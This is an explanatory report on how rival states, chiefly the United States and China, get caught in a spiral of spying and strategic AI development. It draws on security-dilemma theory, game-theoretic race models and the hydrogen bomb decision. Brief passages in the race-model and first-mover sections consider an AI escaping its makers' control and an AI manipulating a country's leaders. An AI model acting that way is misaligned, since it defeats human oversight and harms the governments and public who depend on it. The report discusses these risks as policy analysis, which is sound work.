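# The intelligence dilemma in AI competition between states

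## What the intelligence dilemma is

The intelligence dilemma is a problem that rival states face when they compete over artificial intelligence (AI). In the simplest case, two states, A and B, each decide whether to spy on the other's AI programme and whether to build strategic AI, meaning AI that governments expect to change the balance of military, economic or intelligence power between states. If A does neither while B does both, A falls behind and may not know by how much. If A does both, B has reason to be alarmed and will probably spy and build more intensively than it otherwise would have, even if both states only want to be safe.

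The word "intelligence" has two meanings here. In government it means information about other states, much of it secret, and the agencies that gather and assess it. In "artificial intelligence" it means a machine's ability to do things that take thought when people do them, such as writing software or drawing up a plan. In this competition, the two depend on each other. A government has to rely on its intelligence services to learn more about the capabilities of a rival's machines than the rival publishes. Capable machines, in turn, can do part of those services' work, such as translating intercepted messages or searching software for weaknesses.

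In intelligence work, collection means gathering information about another state, whether through agents, interception, satellites, computer intrusion or open sources. Counterintelligence means detecting, blocking or misleading other states' collection efforts.

### The security dilemma

The reasoning behind the intelligence dilemma comes from an older idea in international relations, the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond and all may end up less secure. The political scientist John Herz, who coined the term, described in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) groups that live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each fears that another will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to escape the power of the rest. That makes the rest less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Since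 no group can ever feel entirely safe, they keep competing for power, even if none of them is greedy.

The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea at about the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, Butterfield (1950) observed that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins. Historians looking back long afterwards often find two parties who were each half in the right, one too wilful and the other too proud, caught in a predicament that set them at cross-purposes. Butterfield saw this predicament as mainly a failure of imagination. *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008) explains that he thought leaders cannot enter into the other side's "counter-fear", because they know that they mean no harm and cannot see how their precautions look from across the border. He also saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming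 this mutual suspicion. Herz disagreed, according to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, a study of Herz's thought, so whether the dilemma has a way out has been disputed since the concept began.

The American political scientist Robert Jervis developed the idea into something closer to a theory by setting out conditions that make the dilemma more or less severe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) begins from the absence of an international sovereign. Because no institution can make and enforce law between states, restraint that would benefit every state if all joined in may ruin a state that tries it alone. A government also cannot bind its successors. A rival that is content today may have new leaders or new ambitions in ten years, when it will still have its weapons.

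Jervis contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. States can seldom protect themselves without threatening others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that large could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German fleet was an instrument against Britain, but the British overlooked that Germany's colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

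Much of the problem comes from uncertainty about intentions, which Booth and Wheeler trace to two sources. First, weapons are ambiguous. A shield looks defensive until its owner also carries a sword. Second, nobody can fully know another person's mind, let alone the intentions of a government that keeps secrets and sometimes deceives. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds. Decision-makers therefore face a dilemma of interpretation, over whether the other side is arming to protect itself or to change the status quo, and then a dilemma of response, over whether to deter or reassure it. In the mid-1930s, for example, British governments had to decide whether to confront German rearmament and perhaps inflame German nationalism, or to accept it and perhaps fall behind at the start of an arms race.

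A government could greatly reduce this uncertainty by spying on its rival to learn its plans. But the rival may discover the spies, and would then have to work out what the spying meant.

### Jervis's two variables

How severe the security dilemma is depends, for Jervis, on two things.

The offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis splits this into two practical questions. Does a state have to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on offensive forces? And given the forces both sides already have, is it better to strike first or to absorb the other side's attack? The first answer mostly affects arms races, and the second affects whether a crisis turns into a war.

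The other variable is whether offensive and defensive measures can be told apart. If they can, a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful by buying only defensive ones, and others get warning when a state starts buying offensive ones. Many practitioners have doubted that the distinction holds. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who had worked on disarmament between the wars, remarked that it depends on which end of the weapon one is looking at. Sir John Simon, then British foreign secretary, replied that some cases are clear even if there is no sharp line between the two. Jervis mostly agrees with Simon and gives the example of fortifications, which cannot occupy enemy territory, but he concedes that in many cases no judgement is possible.

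Putting the two variables together gives Jervis four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive measures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but states' security needs may be compatible |
| **They can be told apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get warning | Doubly stable |

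Jervis thinks most periods of history come closest to the upper right-hand cell. No case fits the upper left-hand cell entirely, but Europe before the First World War resembles it, because statesmen of the time believed that attack had a large advantage. They armed and mobilised on that belief, and the trench warfare that followed showed it was wrong.

Strategic AI most likely belongs in the upper row. Engineers can use a system that finds software flaws to repair them, and intruders can use it to exploit them. A general-purpose model has no equivalent of a fixed gun that points only outwards. Jervis describes a close parallel in his discussion of submarines. A state could reassure its rival by giving up research into hunting missile submarines, because that research threatens the rival's ability to retaliate. But without it, the state cannot know what the rival might be able to do to its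 own submarines, or design protection for them. Defensive research therefore produces the knowledge needed for attack, and AI research is much the same. It is harder to say which column AI belongs in, because that depends on how large and lasting the leader's advantage turns out to be. If 1914 is a guide, a widespread belief in such an advantage could by itself cause much of the damage.

Spying is also hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Jervis lists systems that warn of an attack among purely defensive measures, and giving warning is a large part of what intelligence services do. But he also holds that anything that depends on surprise is almost always offensive, and secret collection works only while the target does not notice it. The target therefore has very little evidence for judging whether a spy is there to warn of an attack or to prepare for one.

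### A term without a settled meaning

"Intelligence dilemma" has no settled definition. George Friedman, an American geopolitical forecaster, uses the phrase for a problem inside the state. He wrote *The Intelligence Dilemma* for Geopolitical Futures after the United States said it had uncovered a large Russian operation against its companies and government. He argues that every government has a moral obligation to spy, on friends as well as enemies, because it must know what others can do and intend to do. To do this it needs an agency that works in secret, but the secrecy prevents elected leaders from judging whether the agency is competent or truthful. Friedman finds the usual remedies weak. The questioners at congressional hearings do not know what to ask. A supervisor from outside the agencies has the same problem, and one from inside may not be able to judge old colleagues impartially.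 He thinks distrusting the agency is no safer, because Stalin had members of his own intelligence apparatus killed, doubted the rest, and ignored their warning of the German invasion.

Joshua Rovner, who teaches international relations at American University, writes in an essay for Engelsberg Ideas that spying may make a state feel safer by improving its knowledge of a rival. But it also unsettles the rival, because the methods for learning about a foreign state are very often the methods for preparing military action against it. Rovner calls this an intelligence twist on the security dilemma. It applies Jervis's second variable, because the target cannot tell collection from preparation for attack. Rovner presents the idea as one side of an open debate, and he gives nearly as much space to how good intelligence calms a rivalry, for instance by revealing that an adversary has no plans to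 attack.

Neither essay is about AI. This report extends Rovner's idea about spying to include strategic AI. As defined here, the intelligence dilemma is that a state leaves itself exposed if it forgoes spying or strategic AI, but pursuing either makes its rivals less secure and more likely to respond in kind. This definition does not include Friedman's difficulty, which still arises when leaders have to act on secret reports they cannot check about a rival's AI.

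The definition fits best when both sides would settle for security. If one is bent on domination, Booth and Wheeler would say that the other faces a "strategic challenge" rather than a dilemma, because the question of how to interpret its rival's motives has an answer. Two states that both want to be left alone can become hostile by misreading each other. Jervis also warns of the opposite error, which he sees in British policy in the 1930s, when leaders who had learned from 1914 how fear causes conflict treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Anyone who applies the intelligence dilemma to a real rivalry is therefore making a claim about motives, usually with little evidence.

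### Two loops

The dilemma works through two loops, one of spying and one of development.

The spying loop starts when A collects information on B's AI programme and B finds out, perhaps by detecting an intrusion into a laboratory's network or catching an engineer passing on documents. B does not know how much A has seen or what A wants it for, so it restricts access, moves work into closed facilities and perhaps plants false information. It also spies more on A, partly to learn what A now knows. Friedman describes such a scramble after the Russian operation became public, when the Americans tried to work out how much the Russians had seen and the Russians how long the Americans had been watching them. A now sees less of B and notices that B is spying more, which gives it reason to collect more. Scholars dispute whether such discoveries cause crises, but the loop can continue without a crisis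 as long as each side keeps hiding more and spying more.

The development loop can start without any spying. A builds a more capable system, perhaps to protect its own networks. B learns of it from a press release or a test result and cannot be sure that A intends it only for protection. B then puts more money and computing power into its own programme, and A sees this as a sign that it was right to worry.

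Whether such a loop levels off or keeps growing depends on the size of each reaction. Suppose each side answers any increase by the other with *r* times as much. If A adds one unit of effort, B adds *r*, A responds with *r*², and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the total comes to 1/(1 − *r*), which is two units when *r* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Jervis argues that when the defence has the advantage, and states do not demand an unreasonable degree of safety, each reaction will be smaller than the step that provoked it, so the race will reach a stable balance. When the offence has the advantage, that outcome is no longer assured.

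AI connects the two loops because it is both a target of spying and a tool for it. B has to react to what it believes A has built, and that belief comes in part from collection. When A hides its programme better, B's estimate becomes less certain, and planners who fear being caught out tend to allow for the worst, which pushes *r* up. A's secrecy against spies can therefore speed up B's development. Advances in AI can also give a state better means of breaking into networks and sifting what it finds there, so a state that develops faster may also be able to spy more, and its rival has to guard against both. Partial restraint therefore has a drawback, since a state that slows its AI programme also gives up some of its ability to watch whether others are slowing theirs. Collection may also ease the competition by showing B that A is further behind than B had feared, which gives B less reason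 to hurry.

The main rivals are the United States and China. In both countries, private companies rather than government laboratories build most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Rovner notes that the two governments routinely accuse each other of large-scale espionage, and companies hold most of the AI secrets they want. Friedman saw the same pattern in the Russian operation, which targeted the White House to learn America's intentions and American corporations to learn its capabilities. He adds that Chinese leaders cannot be certain whether their own operatives steal technology for the state, for private Chinese firms or to sell abroad. A foreign intelligence service counts a company that trains a frontier model as part of a national programme, though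 the company may think of itself as competing with other companies.

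## Why a state that holds back is exposed

A state that holds back leaves part of its security to its rival's decision. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to measure that exposure. In the simplest model, two states each choose once between holding back and competing, without seeing the other's choice. This gives four possible outcomes. The table shows the payoff, or how highly a government values the outcome, for the state named on the left.

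| | The rival holds back | The rival competes |
|---|---|---|
| **The state holds back** | R, the reward for joint restraint | S, the "sucker's payoff" |
| **The state competes** | T, the temptation to compete alone | P, the punishment of a two-sided race |

Each state's best choice depends on the order of these payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. Competing is better whether the rival holds back (T beats R) or competes (P beats S), so both states compete and end up with P, although both would have preferred R. In a trust dilemma, R > T ≥ P > S. A state that is sure its rival will hold back does better by holding back too, but one that expects its rival to compete should also compete. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but who may each chase a hare instead if they doubt the others.

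Spying on a rival's AI programme mostly looks like a prisoner's dilemma. A state that spies alone learns how far the rival has got and which lines of research have worked, and it loses little if the rival never notices. Its payoff (T) is therefore probably higher than the payoff from mutual restraint (R). A state that abstains alone knows only what its rival publishes, while the rival can read its plans. If both spy, both lose secrets, but each still learns about the other's programme. However, T can fall below R when discovery would ruin something valuable, such as a negotiation that both governments want to succeed.

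A state that gives up secret collection also loses its best means of finding out whether its rival is still spying. Most other forms of restraint don't have this drawback. For example, a state that scraps a missile can still watch whether its rival scraps one too.

With strategic AI, it is harder to tell whether T or R ranks higher. A government that expects to control what it builds will prefer a solo lead (T) to joint restraint (R), which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. But if it thinks rushing could produce a machine that nobody controls, it may prefer that neither side rush, even if it is certain to win. The game is then a trust dilemma, and restraint depends on how far the state trusts its rival.

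### How much trust restraint needs

Let *b* be the probability, in a government's own estimate, that the rival will hold back. If the government holds back too, it can expect *b*R + (1 − *b*)S. If it competes, it can expect *b*T + (1 − *b*)P. Holding back is at least as good when *b*(R − T) is no smaller than (1 − *b*)(P − S), which gives the threshold:

*b* ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

A state loses P − S if it holds back while its rival competes, and R − T if it competes while its rival holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma R − T is negative, so a state does better by competing however much it trusts its rival to hold back.

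If R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/(1 + 2), so the government needs to be 67% confident that its rival will hold back. If being left behind would be a disaster, so that S is −20 and the other payoffs are unchanged, the threshold rises to 22/(1 + 22), or 96%. Both governments still like joint restraint best, but each would be right to compete if it saw a one-in-ten chance that the other was cheating.

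The rival also has to judge whether holding back is safe. A government may be confident that its rival has peaceful aims but doubt that the rival trusts it in return, and that doubt is enough reason to expect the rival to compete.

### Three models of an AI race

These numbers were only for illustration. Several researchers have tried to work out where the payoffs in an AI race would come from.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, models two identical countries seeking artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economically or militarily important tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One country is certain to reach AGI first and gains A, while the other gains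 a smaller amount, B, from using what its rival developed. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

Accelerating against a slower rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), the extra chance of winning times the difference that winning makes. If this gain is larger than the danger, *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a coordination game, which has the structure of a trust dilemma. For example, with A = 10, B = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2, so a danger of 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a danger of 4 gives a trust dilemma. With the model's payoffs in the trust formula, the confidence needed is the gain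 divided by the danger, which here is 50% when *c* is 4 and 10% when *c* is 20.

In this model, a country never gains by holding back alone, however large the danger is, because the danger, *c*, is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country that holds back against an accelerating rival still faces the full danger and has a smaller chance of winning the prize. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. In the numerical example, if the second country to accelerate added more than 2 to the danger, that country would do better to hold back, even against a rival that was certain to accelerate.

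They also let the game run over many rounds. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with no known last round, patient players can keep each other in check by threatening to retaliate. AGI weakens that threat because it arrives only once and ends the game. Each round in the model therefore has a fixed probability *n* that AGI does not arrive, and until it does, both countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI. Write K for a country's interim return when both keep to the baseline, and F for its return when it accelerates alone. If each country has to fix its pace for the whole game, joint restraint is stable when:

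((1 − *n*)/*n*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(A − B) − *c*) < K − F

With a gain of 2 and a danger of 1, the left side rises from about 0.11 when *n* is 0.9 to 1 when *n* is 0.5. So as AGI seems closer, holding back has to bring a much larger interim reward. Holding back may bring no interim reward, since a country that accelerates alone could have better products to sell. In that case F exceeds K, and a game that is a prisoner's dilemma when played once remains a prisoner's dilemma.

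Restraint is more likely to last when countries can react to each other. Under a strategy called grim trigger, both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. If AGI is unlikely in any given round, restraint can last as long as both do better in the meantime by holding back than by racing. But the threat of retaliation works only if each side can tell when the other has accelerated. A widespread belief that AGI is close also weakens the threat, because there would be little time left to retaliate.

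In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the beliefs of people who want the United States to race make racing a mistake. The people they criticise believe that the first state to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act above all to survive. But a government that understands this and sees a rival about to pull ahead has good reason to attack the rival's data centres before the project is finished. The racing state could escape this danger only if its rivals did not grasp what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if the rivals thought they might win themselves. The first condition contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed, the scale of the project makes secrecy unlikely, and the racing state may lose a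 race that its rivals think they can win.

A state that got past this stage would still have to control its AI. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its makers if it escaped their control. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower the courts, the legislature and the rest of the state. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a solo race is worse than joint restraint, which puts T below R and makes the game a trust dilemma.

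Katzke and Futerman use illustrative payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for building alone, 1 for a two-sided race and 0 for holding back alone. (The printed table fits their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these payoffs, a state needs just 11% confidence that its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice, and Katzke and Futerman infer that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still be enough. But that figure depends on holding back alone being only one point worse than a two-sided race. Someone who believes in a decisive military advantage would probably put the payoff for holding back alone much lower.

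In an example from the same paper, the United States believes that there is a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards losing control and China building one as equally bad. A government that cares only about survival will then build. On these figures, it would have to be 90% confident that China would not build one before it held back. The example leaves out the dangers of war and of a seizure of power at home. If they raised the risk of building to 30%, the government would need 70% confidence.

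Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) present the newest and most detailed of the three models in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* They ask when two states would find it in their interest to pause work on superintelligence. A state that wins safely receives 1, and a state that loses safely receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W = 1. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe, which subtracts C from what each state receives. They base the 15% on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave disasters of this size at least a 10% chance. C can be greater than 1, which allows for a government that regards losing control of the superintelligence as much worse than losing the race.

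How much racing helps depends on technological uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build it. Two equally capable states that make the same choice each win half the time. When uncertainty is low, at 0.1 on the model's scale, a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time. At 0.2 it wins 68% of the time. For equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds:

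| Winner's advantage (W) | Technological uncertainty | A joint pause is stable if C is at least | Pausing pays even against a racing rival if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the top row, both states race if they think a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If they think it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each should pause whatever the other does. Between these figures, the states face a trust dilemma, and the trust formula gives how confident each must be that the other will pause before it should pause too. The required confidence is 79% when C is 2 and 20% when C is 5.

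A gap in capability complicates this. If one state leads by 0.2 on the model's scale, with W at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1, it should pause once C reaches about 1.4, even if its rival is racing, because it is likely to win anyway. The state behind should keep racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those two values, the leader pauses and the laggard takes advantage by racing, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion.

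The model probably makes a moratorium look more attractive than it would be. In the model, when both states pause, one of them still wins safely and each has an even chance of being the winner, so R includes half of a very large prize. In a moratorium that lasted, neither state would win the prize. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, open letters and new AI safety institutes as signs that governments' estimates of C are rising. They may be right, but this evidence doesn't show whether a government's C is nearer to 1 or to 9. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

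The models differ mainly in whether T is above or below R, which depends on how the danger of racing alone compares with the advantage gained. Abraham and colleagues leave both the danger and the advantage open. Katzke and Futerman argue that the two rise together, since only a machine powerful enough to endanger its owner could deliver so large an advantage. Roussel and colleagues treat them as separate and calculate the threshold at which T equals R.

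The models also differ on whether it can make sense for a state to hold back alone. Abraham and colleagues find no conditions in which it does, because in the RAND model one state's restraint removes none of the danger. Roussel and colleagues do find such conditions, because in the moratorium model the danger comes from whichever state wins, so a state that pauses and still wins spares everyone the risk. All three models treat a state as a single player with settled preferences, though most governments are less unified and consistent than that. They also leave out how news of a rival's progress affects the care each side takes.

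### The argument over keeping a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He assumes that superintelligence would act as a vast workforce of scientists and engineers, and could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough.

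He did not expect the United States to keep such a lead without effort. China could already make chips that were good enough, if more expensive, and in ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal the algorithms it lacked. In the game's terms, he put S close to the worst outcome imaginable and thought the rival quite capable of inflicting it.

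Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead makes AI safer. A country two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, can pause for six months when its systems start to behave in ways it does not understand, or move much of its computing power into safety research. If he is right, the danger comes from how close the race is, not how fast the leader moves, so a comfortable lead would raise T well above the value Katzke and Futerman give it.

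Aschenbrenner has little faith in a treaty. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, and no secret crash programme could have overturned the balance. Under a ban on superintelligence, as under a total ban on nuclear weapons, the first state to cheat would gain an enormous advantage. He wants the United States to wait until its victory is certain, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for accepting common rules.

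That plan requires China to conclude that it will lose and then negotiate, rather than attack while it still can. Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives to strike an opponent's computing clusters before the opponent's advantage becomes permanent. His argument also requires the leading country to give up some of its lead to work on safety. A government that feared China enough to race might not believe its lead was large enough to do so.

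In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept many of the assumptions behind the case for racing but argue against its conclusion. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, and later revise the payoffs. The numbers represent only an order of preference.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower P, the value of a two-sided race, from 2 to 1. They argue that even if an AI did what its designers intended, people could still misuse it or start a war to prevent a rival from having one. Dealing with these problems takes laws, negotiations and public debate, which do not speed up when AI development does. A race also harms the technical research meant to make AI safe. Tests that reveal a dangerous ability are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. And if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long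 to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

They then lower T from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner of a race could dominate everyone else. T now equals R, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because a state now does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but still does better to race if its rival races. The trust formula gives a threshold of 1/(0 + 1), or 100%, so on these payoffs a government should hold back only if it is completely certain that its rival will too.

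Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case therefore rests on the claim that a state's own choice influences its rival's. If the United States races because it expects China to, Chinese leaders may conclude that they have to race too, which would make the prediction come true. In mid-2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think that an AGI race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers were publishing many of their best models for anyone to copy. They also cite a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither Chinese rhetoric nor the public evidence on investment showed that China was pursuing an AGI race.

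If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs are treated as real quantities, we can calculate how much American restraint must influence China to be worthwhile. If there is a 30% chance that China will hold back even if the United States races, racing is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1, or 1.6. Restraint is worth three times the chance that China reciprocates, so it pays if it raises that chance from 30% to at least 53%. This is a large effect, and whether it is realistic depends on China's leaders and on whether they can see the restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a state should do if it knows that its rival will race regardless. They suggest changing the rival's incentives through cooperation, or perhaps through deterrence such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states threaten to sabotage each other's bids for dominance.

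### How large the first-mover advantage would be

Much of this disagreement is about how much a state gains by coming first. In the RAND model, the confidence a state needs before it holds back is proportional to A − B, the difference between coming first and coming second. If governments halved their estimate of that difference, they would need half as much confidence.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers with differing views on what the race would bring, commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In the most direct challenge to Aschenbrenner, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to end the vulnerability of every great power to nuclear attack. To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker would have to get an enormous number of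 things right at the same moment, in an operation it could never rehearse. The defender can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, build decoys, or choose its moves by tossing a coin, which no intelligence can predict without information it cannot get. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city. So a state with AGI and a much stronger army still could not safely invade a nuclear rival without AGI.

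Aschenbrenner expects the opposite because he thinks better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could disable nuclear forces, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Nobody has tested either view. Fearon's seems better founded, because a defender needs only a few surviving weapons, so the attacker has to succeed everywhere. But Fearon assumes that the defender notices the threat in time to adapt, and he admits he has no answer if an AI could manipulate a country's leaders. His argument also applies only to states with nuclear weapons. A country without them could still fare as badly as Aschenbrenner fears if it fell far behind.

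A decisive advantage would require a long lead as well as a powerful AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that has today's systems but not one whose systems are only slightly less advanced. The leader might need to be fifteen generations ahead instead of one. That is hard to achieve if each improvement takes more resources than the last, because followers then need fewer resources to catch up than the leader needs to move ahead. Followers can also train on the leader's output or steal its models. In the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicts that AI will surpass people at almost every economically valuable computer task by the end of 2027. But he thinks poor security at American companies would keep other states close behind, limited mainly by their computing power.

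If AI systems rapidly designed better AI systems, the leading state could move much further ahead of its rivals. But it would also have less time to check what it was building, and it would have no first-mover advantage if it lost control of its AI. If progress were slow enough to be safe, rivals could probably keep up. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that only a sudden leap could bring decisive superiority, because rivals would match a gradual advance or attack in time to stop it.

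On this evidence, the real advantage is probably smaller than advocates of racing believe, at least between nuclear powers. But governments act on the advantage they expect, as they did in 1914. In the same collection, Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, stresses that a leader who believes a rival is about to become invulnerable may attack even if the belief is wrong. The two governments could correct such beliefs by showing each other more of their work. However, Sarah Kreps, who contributed the paper on transparency, sees another prisoner's dilemma here, since a state that opens up while its rival stays closed may put itself at a disadvantage.

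### The hydrogen bomb

The United States faced a decision of this kind after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, a fusion weapon that could be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody yet knew how to build one. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists, led by Robert Oppenheimer, whether the country should pursue it.

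The eight members who met that October all opposed a crash programme. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the United States should never make such a weapon, because its destructive power had no limit and its main use would be to kill civilians. They hoped that American restraint would set an example. They also argued that if the Soviet Union built and used a hydrogen bomb anyway, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its large stock of atomic bombs. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed asking other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

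The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered it intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. On 31 January 1950, President Harry Truman met the three officials he had asked for a recommendation. According to accounts by people involved, he asked whether the Russians could build one, and when told that they could, he replied that the United States had no choice. The meeting lasted about seven minutes, and Truman announced the same day that work on the bomb would continue.

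Truman asked what the Soviet Union could do and decided on that basis, without estimating what it would do if the United States abstained. A government reasons this way when it regards S as so bad that almost no degree of trust would be enough for it to hold back.

Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who did much of the work on the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, thought it would have been a mistake to trust Stalin. He had joined a group studying the weapon in 1948, well before Truman's announcement. In his *Memoirs* (1990) he wrote that Stalin and Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the nuclear programme, already understood the weapon's potential, and that nothing would have dissuaded them from building it. He believed they would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and exploited it as soon as they could. Sakharov knew the Soviet project from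 the inside, but he did not take part in Stalin's deliberations, and no American offer ever tested his judgement.

His account is strong evidence against the hope that the Soviet Union would have followed an American example. It is weaker evidence against the advisers' other claim, that the United States could safely hold back alone. The United States set off its first large thermonuclear device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a weapon that drew part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Herbert York, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and followed soon afterwards, relying on its atomic bombs for protection in the meantime. If York is right, Truman overestimated how much the United States stood to lose by waiting, even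 if Oppenheimer's committee misjudged the Soviet leaders.

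## Why spying alarms the state that is spied on

A government that catches a foreign intruder in one of its computer networks often judges the intruder by what it could do, as Truman judged the Soviet Union. If state A breaks into an AI laboratory's network in state B, B's security staff may later work out which machines A entered and perhaps which files it copied, but not why. The access that let A read those files may also have let it delete them. B's leaders therefore assume that A is planning sabotage, because they would rather prepare for it needlessly than mistake it for ordinary spying. Their response sets off the spying loop, even if A only wanted to know whether it was falling behind.

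The discovery should change B's mind less if spying is common. Let *p* be B's estimate, before the discovery, of the chance that A was preparing sabotage. Let *q* be the chance that a state would break in if it wanted only information. If a state preparing sabotage always breaks in, and B is equally likely to catch either kind of intruder, the chance of sabotage after the discovery is *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). If *p* is 10% and *q* is 20%, the chance of sabotage rises to 36%. But if *q* is 95%, because nearly every state spies in this way, the chance stays just above 10%.

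Where every state spies, catching a spy is weak evidence of a coming attack, but B may still have good reason to act. If sabotage would cost B fifty times as much as the security measures that would prevent it, those measures are worth taking whenever the chance of sabotage is above 2%. A discovery can therefore sustain the loop without causing a crisis.

### The costs of being watched

Michael Herman worked during the Cold War at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications, and later became a scholar of intelligence. His *Intelligence threats*, a chapter in a 1996 book, describes how intelligence collection affects its targets, apart from what the collector learns. Collection adds to the threats that each side believes it faces. It also forces armed forces to take security measures that make them less effective, as when a unit stays off the radio to avoid interception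 and then has trouble coordinating with its neighbours. Intelligence services similarly lose effectiveness because they have to protect themselves against the other side's counterintelligence. A service that suspects some of its agents of working for the enemy has to spend time checking their reports.

These harms occur even if the spy learns nothing useful. They also leave both governments less informed, since each intelligence service is busy protecting itself from the other.

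In *Intelligence as Threats and Reassurance*, a 2011 essay, Herman describes an intelligence version of the security dilemma. During the Cold War, a government gained some confidence about the future from knowing that it had capable intelligence services, but those services depended on collection that alarmed the other side. Some people regard the reconnaissance satellite as the greatest intelligence success of the period because it reduced the fear of surprise attack. Herman accepts that this may be true, but he says East and West hardly saw each other's intelligence as reassuring at the time. He makes an exception for the monitoring of American and Soviet arms agreements, where both sides accepted being watched.

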